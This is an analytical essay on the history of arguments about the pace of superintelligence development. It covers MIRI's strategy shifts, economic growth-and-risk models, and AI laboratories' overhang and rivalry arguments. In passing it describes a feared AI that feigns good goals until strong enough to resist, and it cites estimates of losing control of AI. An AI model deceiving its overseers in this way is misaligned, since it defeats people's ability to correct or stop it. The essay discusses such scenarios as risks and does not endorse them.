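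Like Bostrom in his 1999 reply to Billy Brown, they expected the danger to come from an AI that simply had other uses for the resources people need. They added that it might pretend to be good until it was strong enough to stop. But they hoped, as Bostrom did, that an AI with good goals would refuse to change them, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. The programmers therefore had to choose such a mind from the vast range of possible ones.

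They proposed research in several fields, including mathematical models of self-modifying AI, the emulation of particular human brains, and international cooperation to avoid an arms race. None of this required faster progress in AI. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at the institute, explicitly recommended "differential intellectual progress", an extension of Bostrom's idea about technologies. They wanted work on AI safety to outpace work on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe. Someone who accepts this can still want a good superintelligence soon, but has to pursue it by speeding up safety research.

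The institute nevertheless expected to build the AI itself. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky explained its founding idea: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), a post by the cryptography engineer Wei Dai, include this quotation and a timeline of the institute's plans. In 2013, after renaming itself MIRI, the institute rewrote its bylaws so that it would build a superhuman AI "as necessary". That October, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said that MIRI had turned from strategy to technical research partly because nobody else would make that technical progress.

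### The turn to a worldwide halt

By 2017 MIRI was aiming for a more limited system. People would build the least powerful AI that could end the period of acute danger, for example by preventing others from building a hostile superintelligence, and leave larger decisions for later. MIRI began new research towards this goal and kept most of the results private. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote that the effort had largely failed.

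MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop frontier AI "for a very long time". Its main work would now be public communication and policy. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called relinquishment implausible to the point of impossibility.

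Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They wanted an international authority to monitor even small collections of advanced AI chips, down to about eight of the best chips of 2024. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from the book's online supplement, they replied to people who want responsible developers to stay in front. They wrote that AI researchers have almost no chance of success because they understand their systems so poorly, so it makes no difference whether the "good guys" or the "bad guys" win the race.

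This removes the assumption behind Yudkowsky's 2001 comparison. He had thought a failed ban would be disastrous because it would replace a careful builder facing a 20% risk with a careless one facing 90%. If the risk is 95% whoever builds the AI, attempting a ban with only a 5% chance of avoiding the danger still lowers the total risk to about 90%, and a failed ban doesn't raise it. The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks careful developers are a good deal safer.

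Technical research was meant to lower p in the break-even rule, while a ban by treaty lowers g, the chance that somebody else launches first. In the earlier example, cutting g from 5% to 0.5% reduces the yearly improvement needed to justify waiting from about 4.2 percentage points to less than 0.6.

But a treaty on AI does not reduce h, so people remain exposed to every other danger for as long as a ban lasts. Suppose that launching now carries a 95% risk, and that a fifty-year ban would cut this to 20%. If the background hazard is 1% a year, the ban raises humanity's chance of survival from 5% to about 48%. With the 5.7% hazard that Yudkowsky's 1999 figures imply, the chance would be slightly under 5%, no better than launching at once. So even if AI is almost certainly fatal, the case for a long ban requires the other dangers to be much smaller than Yudkowsky once thought. That is easier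 to accept after a quarter-century in which nobody built a nanoweapon.

In a March 2023 essay in *Time*, responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky wanted governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. This reversed his position from 1999, when he had been willing to risk a hostile AI to prevent a war. His 2023 reasoning is consistent if people would survive a nuclear war, as he already expected in 2000, but a ban enforced this way might itself add to the background hazard.

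### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the extra time mainly to make people more intelligent. According to a footnote quoted in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), both think that humans at their present level of ability should not be attempting alignment at all. They think people should first enhance human minds, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result. Yudkowsky had dismissed uploading in the Plan to Singularity as far too slow to win the race, but its slowness matters less if there is no race.

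He had never been hostile to human enhancement. In December 2002, about when he changed his mind about AI, he offered his ideas on it to anyone who could provide at least $100 million a year and get round the legal problems with the FDA, the American drug regulator. He added that nobody was giving the subject enough attention to support such projects, while computers kept improving. In 2008 he wrote that he was not confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might "switch jobs" if someone found a good enough technique for enhancement.

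Smarter people might also find better vaccines or ways to avoid wars, so enhancement could lower h as well as p. But they might equally find better weapons. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, said in the *Relitigating* discussion that he thought existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than friendly AI, and that a world with more of them would probably reach the same bad end sooner. His objection is strongest if AI research carries on as usual. Under an effective ban, the extra talent would have fewer legal ways to advance AI, though that talent would also make a secret project easier.

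### Was the old plan a mistake from the start?

Wei Dai argued in the same post that MIRI should never have planned to build a world-changing Friendly AI, even if alignment was easy. He thought people usually excuse the plan by saying that nobody knew how hard alignment would be.

His main reason was that a small team cannot rule out problems it has not noticed. A team cautious enough to recognise this would never launch its AI, which would make the project pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless. In the comments he compared the problem to cryptography, where experts have published security proofs that whole research communities could check, and someone has still found years later that an assumption about the attacker was wrong. A secretive team in a hurry would get far less scrutiny on a much harder problem.

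The design also depended on answers to unsettled questions in philosophy, such as what makes something good. Wei Dai had pressed this point in a 2013 post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, where he asked how often people who try to solve philosophical problems get complete and correct answers. Judging by the past, a team was very unlikely to solve every problem it needed to. And if everything had worked, a handful of people would have held enormous power without the consent of the rest of the world, which would not have trusted them with it.

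Others defended MIRI's plan, including Byrnes, who described his comment as a quarter devil's advocacy. He replied that everyone already knew the plan was very bad, but its supporters thought the alternatives were worse. He expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and thought a large international project would have the same unsolved philosophical problems and hidden flaws while also putting great power in a few hands. He argued that listing the faults of MIRI's plan could not settle the matter without a better alternative. Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI while raising a generation of exceptionally intelligent people through cloning or embryo selection. He had been urging the institute to consider enhancement since 2004.

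Wei Dai's post originally said that MIRI meant to build an AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the discussion site where the post appeared, objected. He had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers and remembered a plan to make technical progress, build up a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. He saw a large moral difference between planning to seize power and telling whoever builds a powerful AI how to use it well. Wei Dai changed the wording to "world-altering", but maintained that his criticism was about an earlier period, when the institute did talk of building the AI itself.

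Habryka also recalled a prediction by Carl Shulman, a coauthor of the 2010 paper, that a small team would be able to abandon a design it could not show to be safe. MIRI did eventually give up its research programme, which is some evidence for the prediction, but it stopped because it had no solution. Wei Dai worried about a team that believed it had one. MIRI never reached that point, so no one could see whether it would have held back.

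The charge most relevant to the case for speed is that MIRI helped start the race it now wants to stop. According to an article Wei Dai cited, Legg first encountered the idea of human-level AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and found an investor for DeepMind after Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel. Byrnes doubted that the plan to build a Friendly AI had itself hurried anyone, because DeepMind followed a different line of research and probably never saw MIRI as a competitor. He thought it more likely that the institute had sped up AI by telling people how important it would be. Yudkowsky still wanted AI as soon as possible when he gave the 2000 talk, but he had changed his mind years before he introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

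## Economic models in which faster growth lowers risk, 2020–2026

In 2020, the case for speed reappeared in economics in a form that did not depend on superintelligence. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, argued that humanity is living through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. He argued that faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run.

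The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves and only some learn restraint in time. In Aschenbrenner's version, wealth reduces the danger, whereas earlier writers had expected a friendly AI to do so. Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI and became better known for writing about AI and rivalry with China. He also rebuilt the growth model with the economist Philip Trammell, and their version is now the main statement of the argument.

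### Time spent at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world in which the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the total exposure, or the hazard added up over all future time. Since technology keeps rising, the same total can be added up by level instead of by date:

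X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / Ȧ] dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time spent there, so doubling the speed halves the exposure. Suppose that a dangerous stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.5% a year and takes 80 years to cross. The exposure is 0.4, and the chance of getting through is 67%. At twice the speed the crossing takes 40 years, and the chance rises to 82%.

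In this model, speeding up makes the next few years riskier if more dangerous levels of technology lie just ahead. It is still not a mistake, because humanity had to pass through those levels anyway, though people living through those years may conclude that it was.

Stopping for good is the worst choice in the model. If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924, when the hazard was perhaps much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were reset enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster. But this is an argument against permanent stagnation, and a ten-year pause at 0.1% a year would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 1%.

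As in Binder's model, a hazard that never falls towards zero makes catastrophe certain, because X is then infinite at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that acceleration cannot then make catastrophe more likely, so people who care about long-term survival may as well bet that safety lies ahead. But speed can still change when catastrophe happens, and they acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy. If today's technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year and later technology carries 1% a year for ever, a civilisation that stays with today's technology lasts 1,000 years on average, while one that rushes ahead lasts little more than 100.

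### Safety as a luxury

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, whether by banning risky processes or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. If x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, the hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

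where δ̄ is a constant. In their illustration α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they keep their consumption where it was and spend the whole gain on safety, x halves, which divides the hazard by four and leaves it at half its original level. A richer society can therefore become safer without becoming poorer.

Whether it chooses to do so depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. Once the planner has begun to spend on safety, the best policy keeps the hazard proportional to C^(1−γ)/v, where C is consumption and v is the value of civilisation's future. If γ is 1.5 and v has levelled off, quadrupling consumption halves the hazard. For any γ above 1, the hazard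 eventually falls fast enough that its total over all time is finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain, even under the policy the planner considers best.

Risk therefore rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution. In a plain-language essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner wrote that faster growth makes people richer sooner, so that "society shifts resources to safety sooner". In the later model, people who expect faster growth also take more care before that growth arrives, because they have more to lose.

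In the published illustration, speed improves humanity's chance of survival only slightly. The illustration assumes 2% growth, a γ of 1.5 and a present hazard of about 0.1% a year, which rises for about another 25 years before falling. Under these assumptions, humanity's chance of survival from today is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, the leap would do more harm than good if it came from an invention with a one-off chance of more than 1.1% of killing everyone. Participants in the 2008 survey that Beckstead used put the risk from AI at 5%.

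The result also requires every technology that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule, dividing the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years, while dangerous technology can be sped up. Total exposure to the hazard is finite if the dangerous technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), but infinite if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Speeding up AI while laws and testing methods improve at their old pace looks more like this counterexample than like speeding up all the technologies together.

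The planner may discount the future heavily but must still weigh safety against consumption sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their conclusion. They also deny that their conclusion supports leaving dangerous technologies unregulated, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing about strict regulation sooner.

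### When the danger lies in the advance

A reader of a 2019 draft, commenting in *Existential risk and economic growth*, raised Bostrom's comparison of inventions to balls drawn from an urn, one of which may be black and destroy civilisation. Faster growth seems only to draw the balls sooner, without changing their colours. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard depend on the speed of advance as well as on its level, through an exponent ζ. If policy does not respond, total exposure becomes

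X = ∫ δ̄ A^α Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

When ζ is 0, danger comes only from the level of technology, and doubling the speed halves the exposure. When ζ is 1, each advance carries a fixed risk, and speed does not change the exposure. When ζ is 2, each advance is more dangerous when made faster, and doubling the speed doubles the exposure.

The case for speed is stronger if policy responds well. The value of ζ above which a brief acceleration does harm then rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the illustration. Faster progress gives the planner a reason to take more precautions, and some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new germs, for example, costs the same however many laboratories might release one. Safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself does not have this advantage, and the economists say that their formula overstates the effect. The higher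 limit also applies only after society has begun to give up consumption for safety, which in their illustration is still about 25 years away. Until then the limit stays at 1, so in the model speed is beneficial for now only if hurrying an advance does not make it more dangerous.

In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reframe the question as which growth rate minimises risk. They call that rate "typically positive" and possibly high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, growth can be too fast if risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, but the best rate stays above zero as long as the existing state of the world carries any risk.

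Someone can accept the argument against stagnation and still want technology to slow down a great deal, because the safest speed of progress can be above zero but far below today's. Suppose that the existing state of technology carries a hazard of s a year, and that advancing at speed g adds kg² a year. One unit of progress takes 1/g years, so the total hazard over that time is s/g + kg, which is smallest when g is √(s/k). Let today's speed be 1 and s be 0.1%. If advancing at today's speed also adds 0.1% a year, today's speed is the safest. If it adds 0.9%, the safest speed is a third of today's.

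In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord, a philosopher who has estimated the main existential risks, imagines all progress happening a year earlier. If humanity's end has a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much better quality reached by the end. But if progress also brings the end forward by a year, they lose a year and gain nothing in its place. He compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

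Ord does not conclude that progress is bad. He notes that if humanity's final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that its end has a fixed date is enough to make advancing progress worthwhile on average. He also considers that advancing progress might shift the whole curve of yearly hazards earlier. This is the case in the growth model where danger depends on the level of technology, so humanity skips a year of risk and becomes more likely to survive.

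Ord worries about losing one year of civilisation. The calculations in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* imply that this loss is trivial compared with even a tiny change in the chance of survival. Ord's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that progress is always good in itself than against people who want speed because they believe it lowers total risk. Those people have to show that the danger comes mostly from the level technology has reached rather than from advancing it.

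### Doubts about lasting safety

The philosopher David Thorstad asks why anyone should expect the perils to end. In *High risk, low reward*, he criticizes the 2020 model, which divides workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety, and makes risk rise with consumption. He points out that people who think existential risk is high mostly fear advances in fields such as machine learning and synthetic biology, whatever happens to consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer this well with their later model, which ties the hazard directly to technology, and they say it withstands his criticism.

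His other objections still apply. Research meant to protect people can itself be dangerous, because a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Safety is also a global public good. A country that pays for it bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so governments will tend to spend too little on it, however rich they become.

Military rivalry makes this worse. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive spending on catastrophic weapons at any level of consumption. The wealth effect does little to weaken that motive, because a government that expects to lose a war would risk disaster to avoid defeat, not to raise living standards. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review to which Trammell contributed comments, advised readers against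 changing their views much in response to the 2020 paper.

Humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how long the perilous period lasts. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend, and so has good reason to concentrate on surviving, with one who faces it for a year and is almost certain to die anyway. With a 20% risk each century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two perilous centuries, and doubling its speed would raise this to 80%. If the period would otherwise last twenty centuries, the same doubling raises the chance from about 1% to 11%. Speed helps in both cases, but only if the period ends in lasting safety and the danger is of a kind that speed reduces. In a forum discussion, Thorstad suggested that without a specific argument for such an ending, its chance might be less than one in a million.

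He acknowledges in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage the risks, but he leaves that question aside as too large to settle in the paper. His criticism of the growth models therefore does not address Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's case for a protective superintelligence.

### How much risk prosperity is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked what chance of extinction people should accept in return for the wealth that AI might bring. The paper was published the following year in a journal of the American Economic Association. In his model, the reward for taking the risk is higher consumption and perhaps longer life, and there is no other existential danger for AI to remove.

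In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by a rate g for every year that people use it, at the price of a yearly chance δ of extinction. They should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, since they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the cost is 6% of consumption a year and the gain is 10%, so it is worth using. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and they should stop immediately.

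As people get richer, v rises and the gamble becomes less attractive. When they should stop using AI depends on γ, which also determines whether the growth model ends in safety. With a 1% annual risk of extinction and a γ of 1, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

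In a second model, people face all of the risk once, when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk they should accept. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
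| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies almost no risk, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. That limit does not apply to the value of living more years. For an individual, a lower chance of dying from disease can directly offset a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe.

These results are a problem for anyone who uses the growth model to argue for hurrying AI. The model requires γ to be above 1, because people will spend on safety only if they care less and less about additional consumption. At the values of 2 and 3 that Jones tries, the same assumption makes people unwilling to risk their lives on AI for the sake of growth, so the case for taking a large risk depends on AI's medical benefits.

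If AI does not lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse.

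He also finds that a society willing to accept a 29% risk rather than never use AI should still wait a year if research in that year would cut the risk to 25%. Jones recognises that delay may be best while safety research is making progress. In August 2025, correcting a coding error in an online extension of *The AI Dilemma* showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases where the original results had missed it.

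### Faster growth and faster AI

In January 2025 the economics writer James Pethokoukis used the growth model to argue for speeding up AI. His article *AI acceleration*, in his newsletter Faster, Please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. He reasons that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty shortens the exposure to danger. This argument holds only for the state risk of living with half-developed AI. Hurrying does harm if researchers need time between steps to learn from the last one.

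In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum commenter on Aschenbrenner's work wrote that the case for faster growth probably fails if the risk curve has a very high peak, as it might with AI, because people could die at the peak before reaching the safer side. The commenter preferred to flatten the curve by moving more resources into safety while keeping the same rate of growth.

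The break-even rule determines the best arrival date for superintelligence itself. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. He took the other risks from Ord's estimates. Natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics together came to about 0.003% a year. Counting only these dangers, a year of research would remove about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting would add, and McAleese thought the world could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

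McAleese was less sure about dangers from future technologies, such as engineered pandemics. Their risks added up to about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and McAleese concluded that accelerating AI might be right if they were larger than AI's risk or growing. But spread evenly, 8% a century is less than 0.1% a year, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered AI risk by only about 0.05 percentage points, and McAleese expected it to lower the risk by a full point. On his figures, waiting 50 years until alignment was solved would cut the total risk from 50% to about 5%.

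His inputs therefore favour delay much more clearly than his conclusion does. The result would reverse only if research were about twenty times less productive than he guessed, or if the new technologies brought most of their danger during the delay. He called his estimate of research progress very uncertain, and it rests on little more than the assumption that the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

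Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has since examined what happens when that productivity is unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) divides the danger from AI itself into a state risk, from operating the current model, and a step risk, from training a stronger one. Slowing down would by itself only add to the state risk, but the laboratory in Gan's analysis can use the extra months for safety research, which lowers the danger of every later model.

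His scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the chance of losing control of AI is 75%. Under Gan's alternative, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the original path of development, reaching each milestone no more than a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, and can keep using much of the rest for safety. This cuts the risk to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

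However, if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both keep the delay within a year and hold the risk below Gan's ceiling of roughly 1% a month. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

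## The laboratories' case: avoiding a sudden or hostile arrival of AI, 2010–2026

Several founders of today's leading AI companies became interested in superintelligence through the Singularity Institute and its circle. They too argued that careful people should build AI soon, but their aim was to prevent a worse arrival of AI itself rather than to escape nanotechnology or nuclear war. They feared that AI might otherwise arrive too suddenly for anyone to adapt, or under the control of a hostile government or a careless company.

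### From the Singularity Summit to the laboratories

From 2006 the Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference backed by the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the 2010 Summit and met Thiel at a party at his house. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first large investors.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.) The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic.

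In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Ideas and money clearly passed from the singularitarians to the laboratories. But in his 2015 email Altman assumed that someone would build AI and worried about who it would be, without mentioning its use against other dangers.

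By 2022, the older argument that AI would reduce existential risk overall by helping with other threats had become rare. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, included it in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) among the reasons people had given her for not slowing AI down. In a note, she quoted Beckstead's 2015 version and said she had not heard the argument recently.

Under the break-even rule, if the background hazard h is zero, waiting improves humanity's chances whenever p, the chance that a launch is fatal, is falling. Anyone who wants to hurry must therefore show that p rises with time or that delay would let someone more dangerous launch first, and the laboratories have argued both.

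### The overhang argument

In February 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people could learn from each one while the stakes were low, rather than have only one chance to get things right. The post also argued for "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI should arrive soon and then take a long time to become superintelligent. One reason was that an early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", or stock of unused computing power.

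The argument starts from computers getting cheaper even if nobody uses them for AI. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. If developers train larger systems as soon as they can afford them, each system is only somewhat more capable than the last. If they stop for ten years and then resume, the same budget buys 32 times as much computing power, and AI might advance in months as much as it otherwise would have in a decade. A training run that once cost $1 billion would cost about $31 million, so many more groups could attempt it.

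In 2001, Yudkowsky had already made the point about cheaper computers. OpenAI also argued that people learn to control stronger systems mainly through experience with weaker ones, so an abrupt jump would be especially harmful.

The argument depends on whether a delay would add more danger by making AI's arrival more abrupt than it would remove by allowing more research, but OpenAI estimated neither effect. If ten more years of research would cut the danger by 10 percentage points, the delay does harm if the more abrupt arrival adds 15 points, but is worthwhile if it adds only 5.

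In *Sam Altman*, an online discussion of the post, one reader objected that if AI arrived very soon, there would be a large overhang, because companies were still spending far less on training than they could. If a modest training run had produced AGI in 2023, its makers could have multiplied its computing power by raising more money. Another reader thought OpenAI had a different case in mind, in which people stop working on AGI for ten years and then find that it runs on a small cluster. The first reader accepted this reasoning but distinguished a project that takes ten years of steady work from one that pauses for ten years and then finishes almost at once.

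The overhang argument is strongest against a halt that leaves chip factories running and then ends all at once. It's weaker against a limit on chip production, or against a pause that governments lift in steps so that training runs grow gradually.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that OpenAI was following its own reasoning. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared the company to an oil company that promises to deal with climate change later while it keeps pumping. He argued that a developer who really wanted gradual change would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and GPT-4 was soon to follow.

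### Testing it against the spending on chips

Altman's later fundraising fits poorly with the overhang argument, which supports using existing computers early but not building more of them. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand global chip production. The journalist Garrison Lovely contrasted these plans with the 2023 post in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

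OpenAI could reply that chips in constant use are not an overhang, and that spending on this scale has used up much of the slack the reader had noticed in 2023. That is true as long as development continues. But each new data centre adds computing power that would sit idle during a pause, or that companies could use for a new and better training method. The spending has therefore made the overhang argument against pausing stronger than it was when OpenAI first made it, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the policy.

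The forecast was also that an early start would bring a slow takeoff. For about three years this seemed fairly accurate, since people saw a long series of systems, each better than the last, and researchers learned a lot from them. OpenAI came to see this gradual progress as normal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company now thinks it showed "outsized caution" when it temporarily withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019, because it then expected AGI to come as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already an example of the gradual approach.

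However, Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. This shows that short timelines did not guarantee a slow takeoff, though it does not refute OpenAI, since a later start might have produced an even sharper acceleration. The computing power that companies bought to get AI early can now speed up the last stage of development, where they most wanted more time.

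### The rival argument

OpenAI's 2023 post also warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do the world grievous harm. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on growth and risk before joining OpenAI, made this danger central to his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner drew a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in weapons technology defeated Iraq's army, then the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, even against a nuclear-armed country, since swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its nuclear weapons.

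Aschenbrenner expected China to be able to compete because it could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. If China's rulers got superintelligence first, he argued, they could use robot police and near-perfect lie detection to make their rule permanent.

He also argued that staying well ahead would be safer, because a country two years ahead could delay for six months at a dangerous moment and still finish first, while one two months ahead would have no time to spare. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a few months' advantage could be decisive and either side could gain it by cheating. Cold War arms control had been more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build a few more would have changed little. He thought that once America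 was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on dangerous uses.

The break-even rule needs one more quantity to cover this argument. Suppose a careful developer's launch goes well with probability 1 − p, a rival's goes well with probability v, and each year there is a chance g that the rival launches first. Leaving other dangers aside, the careful developer should wait as long as

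−p′(T) > g(1 − p − v).

The right-hand side depends on the difference between the two developers, not on how dangerous AI is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave Anthropic an 80% chance of success and anyone else 60%. Using those figures as an illustration, with g at 30%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers p by more than 6 percentage points. If the rival would do equally well, there is no reason to hurry. If a permanent dictatorship counts as a failure, so that v is only 10%, the threshold rises to 21 points.

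With a secure lead, g stays at zero until the lead runs out, so waiting does no harm before then. Aschenbrenner's case is sound on this point. But hurrying creates a lead only if the rival does not hurry in response. If each side brings its project forward by a year, the gap between them stays the same and both lose a year of safety research.

The race can also create its own danger. Aschenbrenner observed in a note that governments would have a strong incentive to attack an enemy's data centres before it pulled too far ahead. Gubrud had a similar fear about nanotechnology, and this incentive adds to the background hazard that earlier writers hoped AI would remove. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, argues that his account makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that the existential threats of the 20th century were not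 removed because national security took priority over the security of humanity as a whole.

### American policy and Amodei's version

American policy soon adopted the language of a race. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which sought faster innovation, more data centres and exports of American technology. The administration was less consistent about protecting America's lead. That December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, which helped a rival to catch up in computing power, the resource where America was furthest ahead. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay did better on computing and energy than on politics, and cites looser export controls as one of the failures.

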